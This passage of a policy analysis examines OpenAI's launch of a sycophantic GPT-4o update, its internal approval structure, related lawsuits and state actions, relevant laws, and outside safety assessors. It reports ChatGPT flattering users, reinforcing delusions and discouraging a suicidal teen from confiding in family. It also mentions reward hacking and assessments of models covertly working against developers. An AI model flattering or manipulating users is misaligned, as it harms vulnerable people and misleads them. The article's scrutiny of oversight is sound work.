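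| Retiring or restoring a model | Unnamed; Sam Altman announced GPT-4o's return | Can withdraw a model |

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", weighing scores and testers' impressions together. It didn't say who would approve it. If the manager responsible for growth also signs off on behavior, the new step doesn't provide a second opinion.

The Safety and Security Committee, which is outside management, can also delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, a power OpenAI announced in September 2024. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI has not said whether flattery would count as a safety concern, and neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the committee in their accounts of the April launch.

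The choice of rewards is probably the hardest of the six decisions to supervise, because a reward can have unintended effects. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI investigated why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, a reward designed to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favor answers containing those words over other answers to the same problem. As the words became more common under the Nerdy instructions, their use increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions.

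A researcher who adjusts the reward for one optional style may also change how the model talks to people who never chose it. A small increase in undeserved praise could go unnoticed for much longer than extra uses of the word "goblin", which anyone can search for.

Users have no formal role in these decisions, but they have changed some by protesting. According to Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training*, OpenAI took only about 24 hours to restore GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025.

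### What happened to the Model Behavior team?

Model Behavior, the team that thought the April update felt off, could advise against a launch but had no known power to stop one. Just after the rollback, its head, Joanne Jang, said on Reddit that OpenAI was trying to find a default personality that "might be palatable for all users". She said this was "not feasible" but "we need to get somewhere". TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quotes her as preferring ready-made personalities to "30 sliders on traits".

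Jang was fairly modest about her own team's judgment. In a 2025 post about launching new capabilities, which lennxa partly reproduced in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, she recommended "trusting user creativity over our own assumptions". She was explaining why OpenAI had moved away from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects, and the advice makes sense in that context. But a team that takes this view will find it harder to insist that users are wrong to like a model.

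She also wrote about people's emotional relationships with AI. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* describes her aim as a model that feels helpful and kind without seeming sentient. These statements explain what the team wanted, but not what happened when the product managers disagreed.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* (2025) reports that in August, four months after the rollback, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that Model Behavior's roughly 14 researchers would join the larger Post Training team and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. Jang left the team to start OAI Labs, a group that would invent new ways for people to work with AI. OpenAI confirmed the reorganization to TechCrunch, and Jang confirmed her move in an interview.

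Schwarzer announced in March 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic (exchange4media, *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic*, 2026). It is unclear who took over the team. The best evidence of its current position is undated job advertisements, which describe the work but aren't organization charts.

OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a post in "Personality and Model Behavior", places the team inside a larger one called Personal AGI and lists the job under post-training. Team members build evaluations, work on reward models and are "particularly interested" in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave.

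A second group works on the personality of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, its researchers may improve reward models and turn "qualitative judgments" about behavior into tests and training changes. They also study which behaviors lead to trust, satisfaction, "continued use" and successful outcomes. OpenAI wants these agents to handle disagreement honestly, so the job involves more than pleasing people. But the same researchers could be studying what brings users back and writing the rewards that shape the model. Neither advertisement mentions any authority to block a launch.

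Chen argued for the merger on the grounds that personality work belonged closer to core model development. That is a good argument for prevention, since someone who can change a reward during training doesn't have to object to the finished model later. But the merger does little to give objections more weight at launch, and the people who decided to launch HH already knew about the testers' doubts. A researcher who helped design a model's rewards may also be less willing to call the result a failure.

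OpenAI has had a similar argument about its safety staff. In 2026 it moved safety work into Chen's research organization, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. According to The Next Web, Chen reasoned that safety staff would take part in decisions from the start rather than serve only as a final checkpoint. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product.

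Even the existence of a team can be disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and notes that OpenAI denied it. Preparedness dealt with dangers such as cyberattacks rather than tone, but outsiders would have at least as much trouble finding out who can object to a model's personality.

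### What would a veto change?

The earlier invented example of the April launch illustrates what a veto might achieve. Of 1,000 candidate models, 620 do well with users, and 80 of those are badly sycophantic. The testers object to 94 of the 620. Of those 94, 40 are badly sycophantic and 54 are fine.

| Rule | Models released | Badly sycophantic releases | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
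| Testers advise, but users' reactions always win | 620 | 80 (13%) | 0 |
| Testers can veto | 526 | 40 (8%) | 54 |

The veto halves the number of bad releases, but 40 sycophantic models still get through because the testers didn't notice anything wrong. It also stops more harmless models than sycophantic ones, so a product manager could reasonably resent it.

An arrangement between the two would let the testers hold a launch until a named manager had answered their objection in writing. They could stop it permanently only by persuading someone, so an objection to a harmless model would usually delay it for days rather than end it. The arrangement would also leave a record. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, there would be less doubt about what the testers said and who overruled them.

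### What Anthropic and Meta say they want

Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude, published in January 2026, addresses many of the same issues as the Model Spec. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them use it or rely on it more. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend is good for them and not out of compulsion. By this standard, a high return rate could be good or bad, depending on why people return.

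There is some evidence that such text reached the model. Willison (2026) reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a document that wasn't in its system prompt and that it seemed to have learned during training. This is stronger evidence than publication alone, but a model that can reproduce a rule may still break it.

In a passage of *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* that Willison quotes, Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The constitution also doesn't show how Anthropic makes launch decisions, so an outsider can't learn from it whether the company has ever rejected a model that users preferred for its flattery.

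Meta's team reported live tests of successive versions of its AI characters, so it recorded more about actual decisions than Anthropic does in its constitution. Because the team openly aimed to make the characters more engaging, a critic of Meta has to dispute that goal itself rather than accuse the company of breaking its own rule.

The Meta paper is also limited, because it covers only entertainment characters, not all of Meta's chatbots, and its authors chose what to report. A reader can't tell from it whether anyone argued against a version because it was too engaging.

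OpenAI's position is harder to assess than either of these because it never said whether its rule against sycophancy should take priority over user return rates. Anthropic may privately face the same conflict, since it also sells a product that people can stop using.

### Which launches do the lawsuits concern?

People outside OpenAI have tried to influence its decisions in court. Many of their claims are about sycophancy, but most don't concern HH, the April 2025 update.

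| Action | Model or launch at issue |
|---|---|
| Raine suit, August 2025 | GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024, and versions in use until 11 April 2025 |
| Seven private suits, November 2025 | The May 2024 launch, and use of GPT-4o largely in 2025 |
| Subpoena for 42 states, June 2026 | ChatGPT in general |
| Eight state suits, October 2026 | ChatGPT in general, possibly only before August 2026 |

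Adam Raine, whose parents brought the first of these suits, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before HH was released. His parents allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o in 2024 and that the model encouraged his suicidal thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

In October 2025, the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice relaxed its written rules for conversations about suicide, in May 2024 and February 2025, replacing a clear instruction to refuse with vaguer guidance that kept the conversation going. If they can prove that OpenAI did this to increase engagement, then the company changed the policy itself to serve a metric. The allegation should worry anyone who relies on a published policy to constrain product managers, because the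 company can rewrite it.

After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is not an admission of legal responsibility. In its formal answer of November 2025, it denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, saying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Also in November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven suits in California, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. They also say the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week to get ahead of Google. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT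 to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

The launch these plaintiffs describe took place in May 2024, almost a year before the vibe check on HH, so "internal warnings" does not refer to that check. The four deaths were in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH and restored GG, the late-March version. In May 2025, also after the rollback, ChatGPT convinced another plaintiff, the Toronto recruiter Allan Brooks, that he had invented a powerful mathematical formula.

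These cases therefore raise the question of why OpenAI restored GG, which Altman had also called too sycophantic. That question is more awkward for the company than why it launched HH. The plaintiffs still have to prove that restoring GG contributed to any particular death or breakdown.

### The states

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the June 2026 subpoena on behalf of 42 states. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), the subpoena demands records on model sycophancy, user engagement and retention, advertising, health data, internal policies and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively". The subpoena doesn't establish that OpenAI broke any law.

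By asking about both sycophancy and retention, the states might get test scores as well as charts of daily users. With both, they can ask whether the same people at OpenAI saw the two sets of figures and what those people did when the figures conflicted.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia went further on 14 October 2026 and sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. According to its summary, the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to gain users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice.

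Arizona's complaint bears most directly on the conflict between metrics and policy. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that the state challenges the chatbot's design as well as its marketing. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT simulate compassion to keep users, including minors, engaged for longer. Courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

The states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the suits may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states replied that the newer version isn't clearly less dangerous.

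OpenAI told reporters that it had built age-specific protections and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are relevant if the accusation is that ChatGPT hooks teenagers in general, but they provide little evidence about the few who use it for hours.

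Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates. With such an order, a judge could overrule both the A/B test and the managers who rely on it. A lawsuit can also change a product through a settlement, without any court deciding whether the accusations were right. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

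### What could discovery reveal?

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The most useful documents about April 2025 would probably be ordinary ones, such as the testers' Slack messages, a summary of the A/B test and the training records that list the reward weights. A launch form or meeting note might name the person who approved the release.

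Testimony could fill some of the gaps. A lawyer could ask Jang whether her team requested a delay, and ask Turley what he understood the objection to be. Their answers might differ, but both would be testifying under oath, and the lawyer could compare their answers with messages written at the time.

Whether a court would order OpenAI to produce all this depends on the claims. A plaintiff who stopped using ChatGPT before HH came out would have some difficulty explaining why HH's A/B test matters. Someone who was harmed while GG was the default has a better argument, because OpenAI restored GG in the same few days that it was studying what had gone wrong with HH. The states may have the best argument, because they accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety testing, and OpenAI has admitted that it launched HH without a deployment test for sycophancy.

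The public may not see what the lawyers find. Judges often allow companies to keep commercially sensitive documents confidential, and OpenAI would probably argue that its reward weights are commercially sensitive. Most cases also settle before trial. An attorney general who obtains the Slack messages could use them to negotiate and never publish them.

### Does any law cover a model's personality?

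The eight states rely on general consumer protection laws, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act, which forbid deceptive or unfair business practices but don't mention flattery. According to Tech Times, it is untested whether a trained tendency to flatter becomes consumer deception when a company offers it to vulnerable people on a large scale. OpenAI could answer that it never promised a perfectly candid chatbot, but the states could point to its public Model Spec, which says its models should not be sycophantic.

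More specific laws cover only part of the subject. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that ChatGPT may well qualify. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must remind minors at least every three hours that they're talking to a machine. Neither requirement prevents a chatbot from flattering its users.

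Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that persuaded someone to stop taking essential medication might conceivably fall under the ban, but a regulator would have to show that it used such a technique. Ordinary flattery is unlikely to be covered.

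None of these laws requires a company to test for sycophancy, publish its reward weights or let its behavior experts block a launch. Caution about such a law is reasonable because legislators would have trouble defining undeserved praise, and a badly drafted rule could lead companies to make chatbots that contradict people just to comply. Requiring companies to publish a sycophancy score, or to record who overruled an internal objection, would avoid most of that difficulty because the government wouldn't have to decide how warm a chatbot should be.

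### The outside assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine some of its work from the inside (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but thought the terms fell well short of what Altman had promised in September.

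The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of these projects covers how ChatGPT responds to someone asking for relationship advice.

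Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, comes closest. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab's six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The April flattery could reasonably count as reward hacking, since the model had learned to win approval without giving better answers. But Transluce doesn't mention sycophancy or personality in its plan, and OpenAI chooses which evaluations the team may see.

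Transluce is taking no payment and will decide what its report says, although OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would presumably include a candidate like HH before its launch. It can raise disputes with the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full report.

The restrictions on talking to employees matter most for a case like April's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack". OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to people it hadn't approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the relationships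 over time.

An assessor working under the current terms could have learned of the testers' Slack discussion of April 2025 only from an employee. Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so publicly. The Model Behavior team didn't have that option when managers overruled it, but neither the team nor Apollo could have stopped the launch.
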